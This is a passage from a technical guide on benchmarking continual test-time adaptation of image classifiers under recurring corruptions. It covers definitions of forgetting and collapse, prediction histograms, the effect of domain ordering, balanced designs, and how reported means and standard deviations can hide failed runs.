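A better remedy is to test the frozen copy on held-out photographs from every domain instead of just one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato filled in their matrix this way, testing on every task at every stage. They also point out that testing more often adds rows to the matrix and turns each column into a learning curve.

The set of domains should include clean photographs like those used to train the source model. The junction camera needs to work on sunny days too, but clean photographs never appear in a stream of corruptions, so online error doesn't measure performance on them. Since the model has no earlier visit to clean data, the source model's error serves as the baseline. It also serves as the baseline for mild corruptions that the source model handled better than any adapted version did. Adding a "cycle 0" column of the source model's errors includes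 these losses in the forgetting formula.

With frozen copies, the three failures produce different patterns. The following numbers are invented, and all are percentages of wrong predictions:

| | Fog, just after a fog visit | Fog, just after the next snow visit | Snow, just after that snow visit | Clean, just after that snow visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 45 | 45 | 50 | 6 |
| Model that forgets | 25 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
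| Collapsed model | 80 | 82 | 81 | 78 |
| Model that fails to adapt | 46 | 47 | 51 | 7 |

The model that forgets performs well on the domain it has just seen, but its error in fog rises from 25% to 43% while it learns snow, so the two conditions interfere with each other. The collapsed model performs badly on every domain, including the one it has just adapted to. Collapse also satisfies the formula for forgetting if the model once did better, as RoTTA did, so the formula alone can't distinguish the two. The model that fails to adapt stays close to the source model in every column.

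Chaudhry and colleagues measure the inability to learn separately and call it intransigence. It is a reference model's accuracy on the newest task minus that of the model under test, where the reference has access to the training data of all tasks so far. They note that keeping a model closer to its old weights reduces both forgetting and learning. In test-time adaptation, a natural reference is a fresh copy of the source model that adapts to one domain only. If the fresh copy reaches 25% error in fog and the long-running model only reaches 35%, the ten-point gap is a sign that the long-running model has become worse at adapting. A comparison with the unadapted source model could miss this decline, because both adapted models might still have lower error than the source.

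The tester has to decide whether freezing a copy of the model also freezes its batch-normalisation statistics. If the method recomputes them on each batch, the copy should do the same on the held-out images, and any drop in accuracy then comes from the weights. If the method keeps a running average, a copy saved after snow and tested on fog still uses the statistics from snow, and part of its error would disappear within a few batches if they were updated. Scoring the copy once with the stored statistics and once with new ones separates this temporary error from the error that would remain.

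Full testing takes a lot of compute. The copies of the model make 9.6 million predictions if they are tested after each of 300 visits on 2,000 held-out photographs, in 15 corrupted versions and one clean version. A CIFAR-10-C stream that uses the other 8,000 photographs has only 2.4 million images. Testing on each corruption just before and just after its own visits, and on clean data once per cycle, takes about 1.2 million predictions and keeps the most important comparisons.

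### Two definitions of collapse

"Collapse" has two published definitions, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

Press and colleagues consider a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the pretrained model without adaptation. This definition is easy to apply and shows whether the operator would do better to turn adaptation off, but it requires labels, and the result depends on how good the source model is. On CCC-Easy, the source model was right 34.1% of the time and CoTTA 14.9%. On CCC-Hard, the figures were 1.5% and 1.1%. Both count as collapse, though on CCC-Hard the source model had little accuracy to lose. A vision transformer adapted with EATA on CCC-Medium also counts as collapsed, although it was still useful, with 38.5% accuracy against 42.0% for the frozen model.

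Hoang and colleagues define a model as collapsed if there is a set of classes that still occur in the data but whose share of the model's predictions goes to zero. They regard this state as permanent unless someone resets the weights. In a method that trains on pseudo-labels, this is because a class that the model never predicts produces no pseudo-labels, so no update can strengthen it.

ROID on CIFAR-10-C meets the accuracy definition even though its accuracy never declines. Its error is near 72.7% in all 20 cycles, against 43.5% for the source model. The method did badly from the first cycle and lost nothing between visits. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to the correlated stream and call it a failure to adapt at the beginning. In the recurring stream of *ReservoirTTA*, a slightly simplified ROID had 17.8% error on CIFAR-10-C in the first cycle and 17.7% in the twentieth. The implementations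 and streams differ, but the contrast suggests that neither the corruptions nor their recurrence explains the 72.7% error.

We can't tell from the error rate whether ROID meets the missing-class definition as well. With ten equally common classes, each class can contribute at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. ROID gets 27.3% of images right, so it must still predict at least three classes, but it might predict all ten and be wrong about most images.

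The opposite case is more worrying for an operator. Suppose that 70% of the frames at the junction show cars, 25% trucks and 5% cyclists. An adapted model never predicts "cyclist" but gets 90% of the cars and trucks right, so its overall accuracy is 85.5%. If the source model is right 70% of the time, adaptation looks like a success by the accuracy definition, even though the model has collapsed by the missing-class definition.

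The missing-class definition is harder to apply to real data because it involves a limit and a test is finite, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. For example, a class could count as missing if it gets less than a tenth of its expected predictions over a whole visit. The cut-off affects how many runs count as failures. Short visits make the test unreliable when there are many classes. On ImageNet-C, a visit of 5,000 images contains only five per class, and if a model spread its predictions at random over the 1,000 classes, about seven classes would get none.

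### Prediction histograms when there are no labels

An operator usually has no labels, but can always count predictions. A histogram of how often the model chose each class over a visit can reveal missing classes, and in some cases it even gives a minimum for the error rate. If q is a class's share of the predictions and p its true share, then

minimum error = ½ · Σ |p − q|, summed over the classes

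This holds because any predictions of a class beyond the number of frames that show it must be wrong. If 10% of frames show deer and the model predicts "deer" for 60% of all frames, at least half of all its predictions are wrong.

Hoang and colleagues published such histograms for RoTTA on CIFAR-10-C. As RoTTA's error rose, its predictions concentrated in a few classes. By the last cycle, it labelled almost every animal a deer and almost every vehicle an airplane. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so if each group had merged completely, 60% of the predictions would be "deer" and 40% would be "airplane". The formula then gives a minimum error of 80%. The actual error would also be 80%, because only deer and airplanes would be labelled correctly. RoTTA's average error in that cycle was 70.3%, so the merger was not quite complete across all corruptions.

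Testers can partly predict which classes will merge. Hoang and colleagues used the source model to measure how similar the internal features of each pair of classes were, and found that more similar pairs were more likely to merge later. Before deployment, a tester could therefore list the pairs to watch, which at the junction might be cyclists and pedestrians.

The formula requires the true class shares, which are known for CIFAR-10-C but not for a real junction. A drop in "cyclist" predictions after dark may be correct, because fewer cyclists ride at night. Running the frozen source model on the same frames helps show whether it is. If the source model still predicts cyclists and the adapted model doesn't, a change in traffic alone is unlikely to explain the drop, though the source model could also be the one that is wrong. When the stream is correlated, the operator should count predictions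 over a long period, because a single batch filled by a convoy of trucks looks like a collapse.

A histogram of predicted classes is a good way to detect missing classes but a poor way to detect low accuracy, because errors can cancel out. If a model mistakes 200 cars for trucks and 200 trucks for cars, the total for each class doesn't change. A model like ROID on CIFAR-10-C could have an almost flat histogram and still be wrong nearly three quarters of the time.

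### A two-cluster model of how errors accumulate

Why would a model gradually stop predicting a class? Hoang and colleagues built a small mathematical model to study this. The data are single numbers from two bell-shaped clusters, class 0 with mean μ₀ and class 1 with mean μ₁. The classifier stores its own estimate of each cluster's mean and variance, and it starts with the correct values. It gives every new number the label of the cluster that makes it more likely. Then it moves that cluster's estimated mean a little towards the numbers that received the label:

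new mean = (1 − α) · old mean + α · average of the numbers with that label

This imitates a teacher-student method, with α as the student's share in the average. The variance follows a similar rule.

To imitate a difficult stream, the researchers change some correct 1 labels to 0. Let ε be the share of the numbers labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. The researchers call ε the false negative rate, though that name usually means the share of class 1 that the classifier misses. In the analysis, all errors go in this direction, so every member of class 0 gets the right label. If p₀ is the true share of class 0, the share of all numbers labelled 0 is p₀/(1 − ε).

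#### One step

Take means of 0 and 2, an update rate α of 0.05, equally common classes and ε = 10%.

1. The classifier labels 0.5/0.9 = 55.6% of the numbers 0.
2. A tenth of those come from class 1, so their average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.
3. Cluster 0 only moves when a number gets the label 0, so its expected shift is 0.05 × 0.556 × 0.2 = 0.0056.

The estimated mean of cluster 0 has moved from 0 to 0.0056, and its distance to the other cluster has shrunk from 2 to 1.9944. The general result is a bound on this change. If dₜ is the distance from the expected mean of cluster 0 to μ₁ after step t, then

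dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ α · p₀ · ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − dₜ₋₁/(1 − εₜ) )

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.5 × (2 − 2/0.9) = −0.0056, so the bound is exact here. A negative value means the clusters are moving closer together.

#### Constant and growing error

If ε stays at 10%, the drift stops by itself. The numbers labelled 0 always average 0.2, and cluster 0 can't move past the average of the numbers it receives. It covers half the remaining distance about every 25 steps, reaches 0.19 after 100 steps, and then stays just below 0.2. The update rate affects how long this takes but not where the cluster ends up. With α = 0.001, the usual value for CoTTA's teacher, covering half the distance takes about 1,250 steps.

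If ε grows, the destination moves too:

| ε | Share of numbers labelled 0 | Where cluster 0 would settle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 71.4% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 |

At 50%, the classifier has collapsed in the missing-class sense, because it labels everything 0 even though half of the numbers belong to class 1. Cluster 0 is now centered in the middle of all the data, and its variance has grown from 1 to 2 to cover both groups. Cluster 1 gets no more numbers, so it can't recover.

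The error can grow because the drift causes new errors. When cluster 0 is at 0.2 instead of 0, the boundary between the classes moves from 1.0 to 1.1, assuming cluster 1 and both variances stay the same. The classifier then misses 18.4% of class 1, up from 15.9%. Those extra errors raise ε, which moves cluster 0 further.

Hoang and colleagues' condition for collapse is that ε stays above 1 − dₜ₋₁/|μ₀ − μ₁| for long enough. In the example, ε has to exceed half the current mean of cluster 0. This condition isn't sufficient on its own. A constant error of 10% satisfies it at every step, because the mean of cluster 0 never quite reaches 0.2, yet the clusters never merge. The researchers also require ε to keep rising towards the true share of class 1, which a constant error doesn't do.

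#### The simulation and its assumptions

The simulation used these clusters, each with variance 1, and the same update rate. It supplied 6,000 numbers over 600 steps, ten at a time, and changed 10% of the correct 1 labels to 0 at each step. Although this percentage stayed constant, the total error grew, predictions of class 0 became steadily more common, and the clusters merged into one with the mean and variance that the theory predicts. Without the label changes, the classifier remained accurate.

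A low but steady rate of wrong labels can therefore be enough to cause collapse if the damage feeds back into later labels. But the analysis assumes that errors occur at random within class 1, even for numbers far from the boundary. Ordinary mistakes happen close to the boundary and have a different effect. If the classifier splits the simulated data at 1, the numbers labelled 0 average −0.17, so cluster 0 moves slightly away from cluster 1. For the same 15.9% error rate, the formula gives an average of +0.32. The model therefore describes confident mistakes, which heavy corruption may cause, better than it describes mistakes near the boundary.

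The analysis also keeps the mix of classes fixed, although the mix changes constantly in the correlated stream it is supposed to explain. The model has no domains, such as fog or snow, so no condition can return. It therefore explains how a classifier can collapse through its own updates, but doesn't address whether switching between conditions makes things worse.

*ReservoirTTA* gives a theoretical argument that accounts for domains. Each domain has its own best weights, surrounded by a region of radius β, and adaptation outside that region leads to collapse. A model can leave the region through the random part of its updates, whose variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the risk rises even if the camera sees only fog. It can also end up outside when the domain changes. If the best weights for fog lie more than β away from the best weights for snow, a model that has adapted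 perfectly to fog starts its snow visit outside the safe region for snow. The argument assumes that the random parts of successive updates are independent, and β would be hard to measure in a real network. Still, a tester can check the prediction that, if switching matters, a stream that switches domains should fail sooner than an equally long stay in one domain.

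## Varying the order of the domains

An adapting model carries its weights from one domain to the next, so its error in a domain such as fog can depend on which domains came before. Adapting badly to one domain early in the stream can ruin its performance for the rest of the stream.

In *Family Matters*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues report error rates for a vision transformer that trains on its own pseudo-labels during one cycle of ImageNet-C. Its error averages 45.8% over the first nine corruptions, then jumps to 93.8% on the tenth, fog. On brightness, which comes next, the error is 98.5%, although the source model gets only 26.4% of those images wrong. The error stays above 98% for the last four corruptions.

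If fog broke the model, the position of fog largely determines the score. Suppose the error is 46% before the break and 98% from then on. The average over the cycle is 98% if fog comes first and 49.5% if it comes last, even though the method and images are the same. A single ordering can't show whether fog caused the break, because the model may have been close to failure after nine visits, and any corruption in tenth place might have broken it. To find out, a tester has to put fog in a different position.

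### How much the order changes the score

Press and colleagues ran each method on ten orderings of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5, one cycle per ordering. Their own method, RDumb, is ETA with a reset every 1,000 updates.

| Method | Accuracy over ten orderings |
|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 18.0 ± 0.0% |
| Batch-normalisation statistics only | 31.5 ± 0.02% |
| Tent | 15.6 ± 3.5% |
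| EATA | 41.8 ± 0.98% |
| ETA | 43.8 ± 0.33% |
| RDumb | 46.5 ± 0.15% |

The first two rows are controls. Neither method keeps anything between batches, and every ordering contains the same corruptions, so their scores should barely change with the order, and the results match this. Tent recomputes the same statistics but also changes weights that persist, and its spread is 175 times as large. Resets limit how long earlier domains can influence the model. RDumb resets after 1,000 updates, which in batches of 64 cover 64,000 images, or about one and a quarter visits. It has the smallest spread of the four methods that change weights.

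These spreads may be unreliable, however. Press and colleagues don't define the figure after the plus-minus sign. The same table gives results for ten orderings of a second dataset, whose 12 corruptions take the geometry of the scene into account. The accuracies differ from those on ImageNet-C, but the spreads are identical in all ten rows. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of spreads was probably copied from the other, and the table doesn't show which is right. It would be worth checking a later version of the paper or rerunning the public code before relying on them.

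Random orderings spread the hard domains through the cycle. Researchers have also sorted the 15 corruptions by the source model's error at severity 5 and run several methods from easiest to hardest and from hardest to easiest. The table shows error rates for Tent and for two mean teachers, which differ in the loss that trains the student to match the teacher. One of them uses a symmetric loss, which adds a second term with the roles of student and teacher swapped.

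| Method | CIFAR-10-C, hardest first | CIFAR-10-C, easiest first | ImageNet-C, hardest first | ImageNet-C, easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.6% | 20.2% | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Mean teacher, cross-entropy | 19.2% | 17.1% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Mean teacher, symmetric cross-entropy | 18.9% | 16.7% | 63.5% | 51.5% |

Starting with the easy corruptions usually helped on these two datasets, probably because most pseudo-labels are correct in easy domains, so the model has improved by the time it reaches the hard ones. Tent on CIFAR-10-C was an exception, but the difference was 0.6 points and could be noise. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error was 66.9% with the hardest first and 52.1% with the easiest first.

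The order can also change which method performs better. On ImageNet-C, Tent beats the symmetric mean teacher by 0.7 points when the hardest corruptions come first and loses by 8.7 points when they come last.

The standard continual protocol starts with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. On ImageNet-C, these were the three hardest corruptions for the source model in the sorting experiment, so the standard order gives that model almost the hardest possible start. For the vision transformer in *Family Matters*, the same three are slightly easier than average, and contrast is the hardest by a wide margin. Testers who want an easy-to-hard stream therefore have to re-sort the corruptions for each source model.

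Doloriel and colleagues also tested ten shuffled cycles, but they reset the model to the source weights before each one. Each cycle therefore tests only one ordering, and the results provide no evidence about return visits to a domain. Their method, M2A, trains a model to give the same prediction for an image and for copies with part of the content removed. One version hides a square block of the image, and another removes some of its low-frequency content (coarse shapes and shading).

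On ImageNet-C, the block version's error was between 37.5% and 37.8% in six of the ten shuffled cycles and between 41.1% and 41.8% in the other four. With the standard ordering and three seeds, it was 37.4 ± 0.1%. A test that varied only the seed would have made the method look very stable and missed the increase in error of almost four points in four of the ten orderings.

The low-frequency version moved the other way, from 43.6% in the standard ordering to between 41.6% and 41.9% in the shuffled ones. The standard ordering therefore favours one version and penalises the other, which widens the gap between them to 6.2 points, compared with an average of about 2.5 points over the shuffled cycles.

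By this test, the low-frequency version is among the steadiest methods in the table. Yet when Doloriel and colleagues repeated the standard ordering ten times without resets, its average error reached 91.7% in the last cycle. Steady results over many single cycles clearly don't guarantee stability when the domains return. (The accompanying text describes large swings for a third version, which removes content at all frequencies, but the table doesn't include that version.)

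### Drawing the orderings

Fifteen corruptions can be ordered in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, ways, so a test can only sample the orderings. Four domains have only 24 orderings, so a tester can run them all. Press and colleagues ran all 24 orderings of four ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for tuning when they chose the reset interval for RDumb.

For a larger number of domains, the procedure is simple:

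1. Draw the orderings at random before running any method, and publish the list together with the seed that produced it.
2. Run every method on the same list.
3. Include the frozen source model and the method that only recomputes batch statistics, since their scores show how much variation occurs without any carried-over weights.

Drawing the list in advance keeps a tester from quietly replacing an ordering on which a favourite method fails.

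Random samples of orderings rarely include extreme cases. Only one ordering in 455 starts with the three kinds of noise, so a sample of ten will almost certainly not include one. It makes sense to add an easy-to-hard and a hard-to-easy ordering but report them separately, because including them in the average would make it a poor estimate for a typical ordering.

A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.7 to 1.8 times the value calculated from ten orderings, or 0.5 to 6.3 times the value calculated from three. A small sample can miss rare failures too. The error of SAR, the method of Niu and colleagues, was 49.7% in one of the ten shuffled ImageNet-C cycles and between 43.1% and 43.9% in the other nine, so a test with fewer orderings could easily have missed the bad one.

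### Comparing methods on the same orderings

If every method runs on the same list, a tester can compare two methods within each ordering. In this invented example, the figures are error rates:

| Ordering | Method A | Method B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 26% | 2 |
| 2 | 27% | 28% | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 33% | 3 |
| 4 | 33% | 35% | 2 |
| 5 | 36% | 38% | 2 |
| Mean | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.7 |

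From the means and standard deviations alone, the methods look indistinguishable. The difference of 2 points has a standard error of √(4.7²/5 + 4.9²/5) = 3.1 points. But A wins on every ordering, and the standard error of the paired difference is only 0.7/√5 = 0.3 points. The reason is in the variance of a difference:

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large here because both methods do worse on the same orderings, and subtracting one method's result from the other's removes this shared effect. Both methods should also use the same seed, so that they receive the same images in the same batches.

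Pairing helps little when the methods struggle with different orderings, as happened in the shuffled ImageNet-C results. REM, another masking method, uses the network's attention to choose what to hide.

| Shuffled cycle | M2A, block | REM | M2A − REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 39.4% | −1.9 |
| 2 | 41.4% | 39.5% | +1.9 |
| 3 | 37.7% | 39.6% | −1.9 |
| 4 | 41.8% | 39.5% | +2.3 |
| 5 | 37.6% | 39.5% | −1.9 |
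| 6 | 37.7% | 39.8% | −2.1 |
| 7 | 37.8% | 39.8% | −2.0 |
| 8 | 41.1% | 39.4% | +1.7 |
| 9 | 37.8% | 39.6% | −1.8 |
| 10 | 41.4% | 39.9% | +1.5 |
| Mean | 39.2% | 39.6% | −0.4 |

Doloriel and colleagues call block masking the leading approach on these streams. Across ten orderings, its average lead over REM is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.6, which is too uncertain to show which method is better on average. On the standard ordering alone, M2A leads by 1.8 points. The appendix doesn't specify whether both methods received the same ten orderings, but REM's scores vary so little that the standard error is 0.6 with or without pairing.

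### Separating orderings from seeds

If each run uses both a new ordering and a new seed, the spread across runs combines their effects. A crossed design separates them by running every ordering with every seed. The seed should fix the sequence of images within each domain, so that seed 1 always gives the foggy images in the same sequence, whichever domains came before.

The error with ordering i and seed j can then be written as

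E(i, j) = μ + oᵢ + sⱼ + rᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, oᵢ is the effect of the ordering and sⱼ the effect of the seed. The remainder rᵢⱼ covers combinations, for example a run of difficult pictures that only does damage right after a visit to noise. If these effects are independent, their variances add up:

Var(E) = σ²_order + σ²_seed + σ²_rest

Here is an invented example with three orderings and three seeds:

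| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering 1 | 28% | 27% | 29% | 28% |
| Ordering 2 | 28% | 30% | 32% | 30% |
| Ordering 3 | 34% | 36% | 35% | 35% |
| Mean | 30% | 31% | 32% | 31% |

The calculation starts with the remainder:

1. Subtract the row mean and the column mean from each entry and add the overall mean. For ordering 1 with seed 1, this gives 28 − 28 − 30 + 31 = 1. The nine squared results add up to 6. Dividing by (3 − 1) · (3 − 1) = 4 gives σ²_rest = 1.5.
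2. The ordering means of 28, 30 and 35 have a variance of 13. Each is an average over three seeds, so the remainder contributes 1.5/3 = 0.5 to that variance. This leaves σ²_order = 12.5.
3. The seed means of 30, 31 and 32 have a variance of 1. Subtracting 0.5 again leaves σ²_seed = 0.5.

The total is 14.5, and orderings account for 86% of it. (The seed's own effect cancels out in step 2 because every ordering uses the same seeds, and the same is true of the orderings in step 3.)

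The result matters for planning, because it shows where extra runs are most useful. With a orderings and b seeds, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²_order/a + σ²_seed/b + σ²_rest/(a·b)

With the same invented variances, nine runs can give very different precision:

| Nine runs | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 ordering with 9 seeds | 3.6 points |
| 3 orderings with the same 3 seeds | 2.1 points |
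| 9 orderings, each with its own seed | 1.3 points |

The first design is also the most misleading, because its nine scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and dividing by √9 would suggest a standard error of 0.5 points, about a seventh of the real one. The third design gives the most precise mean but can't separate the two sources of variation. A reasonable compromise is to run a small crossed test first, then spend the remaining runs on new orderings if ordering matters more.

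The published spreads for CCC have a similar problem. At each difficulty level, Press and colleagues report one mean and one spread for nine runs, which combine three orderings with three transition speeds. RDumb's accuracy on CCC-Medium, for example, is 38.9 ± 1.4%, but readers can't tell whether the spread comes from the order or the speed. If all nine scores were published, readers could do the calculation above with speeds in place of seeds.

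Different "orderings" in CCC contain different data, because the software draws each new corruption at random. One run may contain more fog than another. The method that only recomputes batch statistics had a spread of 0.02 across the ten ImageNet-C orderings but 0.74 on CCC-Medium. This method keeps nothing from earlier batches, so most of the variation on CCC-Medium must come from differences in the images.

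Speed also affects which corruptions a run contains. On CCC-Medium, switching from one corruption to another takes about 34 steps on average. A run of 7.5 million images therefore fits about 221 switches at 1,000 images per step, but only about 44 at 5,000.

### Balanced designs

In a random sample of orderings, fog may come early most of the time and contrast late. A balanced design, also called a Latin square, uses as many orderings as there are domains and puts each domain in each position exactly once. The easiest way to make one is to move the first corruption to the end of the list and repeat until there are 15 orderings.

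Balanced orderings let a tester measure decline within a cycle. Each corruption appears once in every position across the 15 runs, so differences in difficulty cancel out when errors are averaged by position. If the average error rises from the first position to the last, the model is getting worse during the cycle. With the standard ordering alone, JPEG compression always comes last, so its error reflects both the difficulty of JPEG images and the 14 visits before them.

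Moving the first item to the end leaves the neighbours almost unchanged, however. Each corruption still follows the same one in 14 of the 15 orderings. If fog is only a problem after snow, the design may never reveal it. A better design also balances the neighbours. For four conditions at the junction, four orderings are enough:

| Ordering | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
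| 1 | Fog | Night | Snow | Rain |
| 2 | Night | Rain | Fog | Snow |
| 3 | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog |
| 4 | Snow | Fog | Rain | Night |

In a balanced Latin square, each domain appears once in every position and directly follows every other domain once. With 15 domains, however, the usual construction needs 30 orderings, and each domain directly follows every other one twice.

### Repeating one ordering or reshuffling each cycle

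In a recurring stream, researchers must also choose whether to keep the same domain order in every cycle or change it each time. Hoang and colleagues repeat one order 20 times, as do Lim and colleagues in their four-corruption stream.

Repeating the same ordering makes cycles easy to compare. Fog always returns after the same gap and follows the same corruption, so a change in its error between cycles 1 and 20 can't come from a change in order. But the result may hold only for that ordering. Testing the simple rotations described above does little to show whether it holds for others, because after the first cycle they all repeat the same circular sequence and differ only in where they started.

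Reshuffling the domains each cycle is closer to real weather, which has no fixed sequence, but it makes the gaps between visits to the same domain uneven. With 15 domains, anywhere from 0 to 28 other visits can separate two consecutive appearances of fog. At 5,000 images per visit, that is up to 140,000 images, compared with a constant 70,000 when the order repeats. If one cycle ends with a domain and the next begins with it, the gap is zero and the two visits merge into one. This has a 1 in 15 chance of happening at each change of cycle, or about 1.3 times on average in a run of 20 cycles. The tester can prevent it by reshuffling again whenever a new cycle would start with the domain that has just ended.

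The best way to measure forgetting is to repeat one ordering of the domains within each run and use a different ordering in the next run. Changes in order then don't affect the comparison between a run's first and last cycles, and the tester can average the change in error over the orderings and compare methods. Runs that reshuffle the domains every cycle are a useful second test. If a model performs well on every repeated ordering but fails when the order keeps changing, the tester can check whether long gaps between visits to a domain are the cause by plotting the model's error on each return against the length of the gap.

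## What a mean and its spread show and hide

A test with 15 domains, ten cycles and three runs produces 450 error rates, which most papers condense into one mean, often with a spread. For example, when Doloriel and colleagues ran ten cycles of ImageNet-C, the low-frequency version of M2A had an overall error of 64.7%. That number averages over domains, cycles and runs, and averaging over each can hide a different kind of failure.

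### Averages over domains, cycles and runs

Averaging over domains gives one figure per cycle, which can hide a problem in one condition, as it did with the driving scenes. In a single cycle of ImageNet-C, two other methods that Doloriel and colleagues list, PAID and Continual-MAE, have nearly the same average error, 42.2% and 42.5%. In fog, however, PAID misclassifies 42.1% of the images and Continual-MAE 64.3%, which is worse than the frozen source model's 57.7%. With 15 domains, an extra 15 points of error in one domain raises the average by only one point.

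The average over cycles depends on when the tester stops. On the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream of Hoang and colleagues, RoTTA starts well and then declines, while RDumb stays level because it restores the source weights after every 1,000 images.

| Cycles in the test | RoTTA, average error | RDumb, average error | RoTTA, last cycle | RDumb, last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 31.1% | 24.6% | 31.1% |
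| 3 | 26.6% | 31.8% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 30.3% | 31.8% | 38.2% | 31.9% |
| 6 | 32.4% | 31.8% | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 39.7% | 31.9% | 54.1% | 32.1% |
| 20 | 51.3% | 31.9% | 70.3% | 32.4% |

RoTTA's average error is about five points lower than RDumb's over three cycles but 19 points higher over 20. After five cycles, RoTTA's average is still lower because it includes the good early cycles, even though RDumb did better in cycles 4 and 5. RoTTA's 20-cycle average of 51.3% doesn't represent its error at either the start or the end of the test.

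Two methods can also reach the same average in different ways. On ImageNet-C, EATA and a method called MECTA both average 89.0% error over 20 cycles, which is worse than the 82.0% of the source model without adaptation. EATA's error was about 60% in the first two cycles and rose to 99.0%, while MECTA's went from 77.2% to 90.8%. An operator who replaced the model after two cycles would be much better off with EATA.

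Unlike domains, runs are repetitions of the same test, so the spread across them normally measures how much repeated results differ. Testers usually average over the domains within each run before comparing runs, which shrinks any disagreement limited to one domain. For example, in a single cycle of CIFAR-100-C, low-frequency masking has an average error of 30.7%, reported without a spread. Its error is 14.6 ± 0.1% on brightness but 62.2 ± 21.4% on pixelation. If the runs differed only on pixelation, the average over all 15 domains would have a spread of just 21.4/15 = 1.4 points.

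### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The figure after a plus-minus sign can be any of three quantities. Let x₁ to xₙ be the scores of n runs and x̄ their mean:

- Standard deviation: s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )
- Standard error of the mean: s/√n
- 95% confidence interval for the mean: x̄ ± t · s/√n

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the number of runs. It is 4.30 for three runs and approaches 1.96 as the number grows.

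Suppose three runs have errors of 25%, 27% and 32%. Their mean is 28%, and the squared deviations are 9, 1 and 16, which add up to 26. The standard deviation is √(26/2) = 3.6 points, the standard error is 3.6/√3 = 2.1, and the 95% confidence interval is 28 ± 9.0. A paper could report the same three runs as 28 ± 3.6, 28 ± 2.1 or 28 ± 9.0, so it needs to state which quantity follows the ± sign.

The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ. More runs make the estimate of it more reliable, but they don't tend to make it smaller. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is, and it shrinks with more runs. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If many testers repeated the whole experiment and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

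| Runs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 s | mean ± 2.48 s |
| 5 | 0.45 s | mean ± 1.24 s |
| 10 | 0.32 s | mean ± 0.72 s |
| 30 | 0.18 s | mean ± 0.37 s |

With three runs, the interval extends about two and a half standard deviations to each side, so readers who treat the printed standard deviation as the uncertainty of the mean underestimate it considerably. With ten runs, they overestimate it slightly.

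The most useful quantity depends on the decision. The operator of one junction camera gets one run, so the standard deviation is more relevant than the standard error. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better on average needs the standard error or the interval.

A second formula for the standard deviation divides by n instead of n − 1. It describes the spread of the runs at hand, while dividing by n − 1 corrects for calculating the mean from the same few scores. In the example, dividing by n gives 2.9 points instead of 3.6. The difference is easy to overlook because NumPy divides by n by default, while PyTorch divides by n − 1.

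A standard deviation is most informative when the scores form a single cluster around the mean. If they are roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of runs lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and the t-interval covers the true mean about as often as it should. When some runs collapse and others keep working, the scores no longer form a single cluster.

### Three runs behind one mean

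Doloriel and colleagues ran low-frequency masking with three seeds and report the mean and standard deviation of its error for each cycle. The error was 43.6 ± 0.4% in the first cycle, 42.7 ± 2.7% in the second, 55.8 ± 25.3% in the third and 60.9 ± 33.8% in the fourth. The frozen source model's error was 56.2% in every cycle.

What could three runs with a mean of 60.9 and a standard deviation of 33.8 look like? The run-level errors that follow are inferences from the published summaries, not published run data, and any mistake in the table would carry over into them. The calculation is simple if two runs have the same error a and the third is higher by D:

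1. The mean is a + D/3, and the standard deviation is D/√3.
2. D is therefore 33.8 × 1.73 = 58.5 points.
3. The two equal runs are at 60.9 − 58.5/3 = 41.4%.
4. The third run is at 41.4 + 58.5 = 99.9%.

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes also gives 99.9% error. Two runs were apparently still working in cycle 4, while the third had failed completely. The mean error of 60.9% doesn't represent any of the runs, since the closest is 19 points away.

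The two lower runs don't have to be equal. Two runs at 80.4% and one at 21.9% would produce the same mean and spread, but an error of 21.9% isn't credible, because the best method in that cycle, block masking, had an error of 34.2%. If no run of low-frequency masking beat that, the highest run must have had an error of at least 98.9%, so a complete failure is very likely. The errors of the other two runs are less certain and could be as far apart as 34% and 50%.

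The mean is also misleading under Press and colleagues' definition of collapse, which is accuracy below the source model's. In cycle 3, the mean error of 55.8% is just below the source model's 56.2%, so the method appears not to have collapsed, although one run probably had an error near 85%. In cycle 4, the mean error is above the source model's, so the method appears to have collapsed, although two of the three runs probably still had errors about 15 points lower than the source model's.

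The same approach gives a rough picture of the later cycles. In the table, the two lower runs are assumed to be equal through cycle 6. From cycle 7 on, that assumption would put the highest run above 100%, so the highest run is set to 99.9% and the other two are calculated.

| Cycle | Published error | Lowest run | Middle run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.8 ± 25.3% | 41% | 41% | 85% |
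| 4 | 60.9 ± 33.8% | 41% | 41% | 100% |
| 5 | 61.9 ± 33.0% | 43% | 43% | 100% |
| 6 | 63.5 ± 31.6% | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| 7 | 66.1 ± 29.6% | 45% | 54% | 100% |
| 8 | 76.1 ± 23.2% | 54% | 75% | 100% |
| 9 | 84.7 ± 18.9% | 64% | 91% | 100% |
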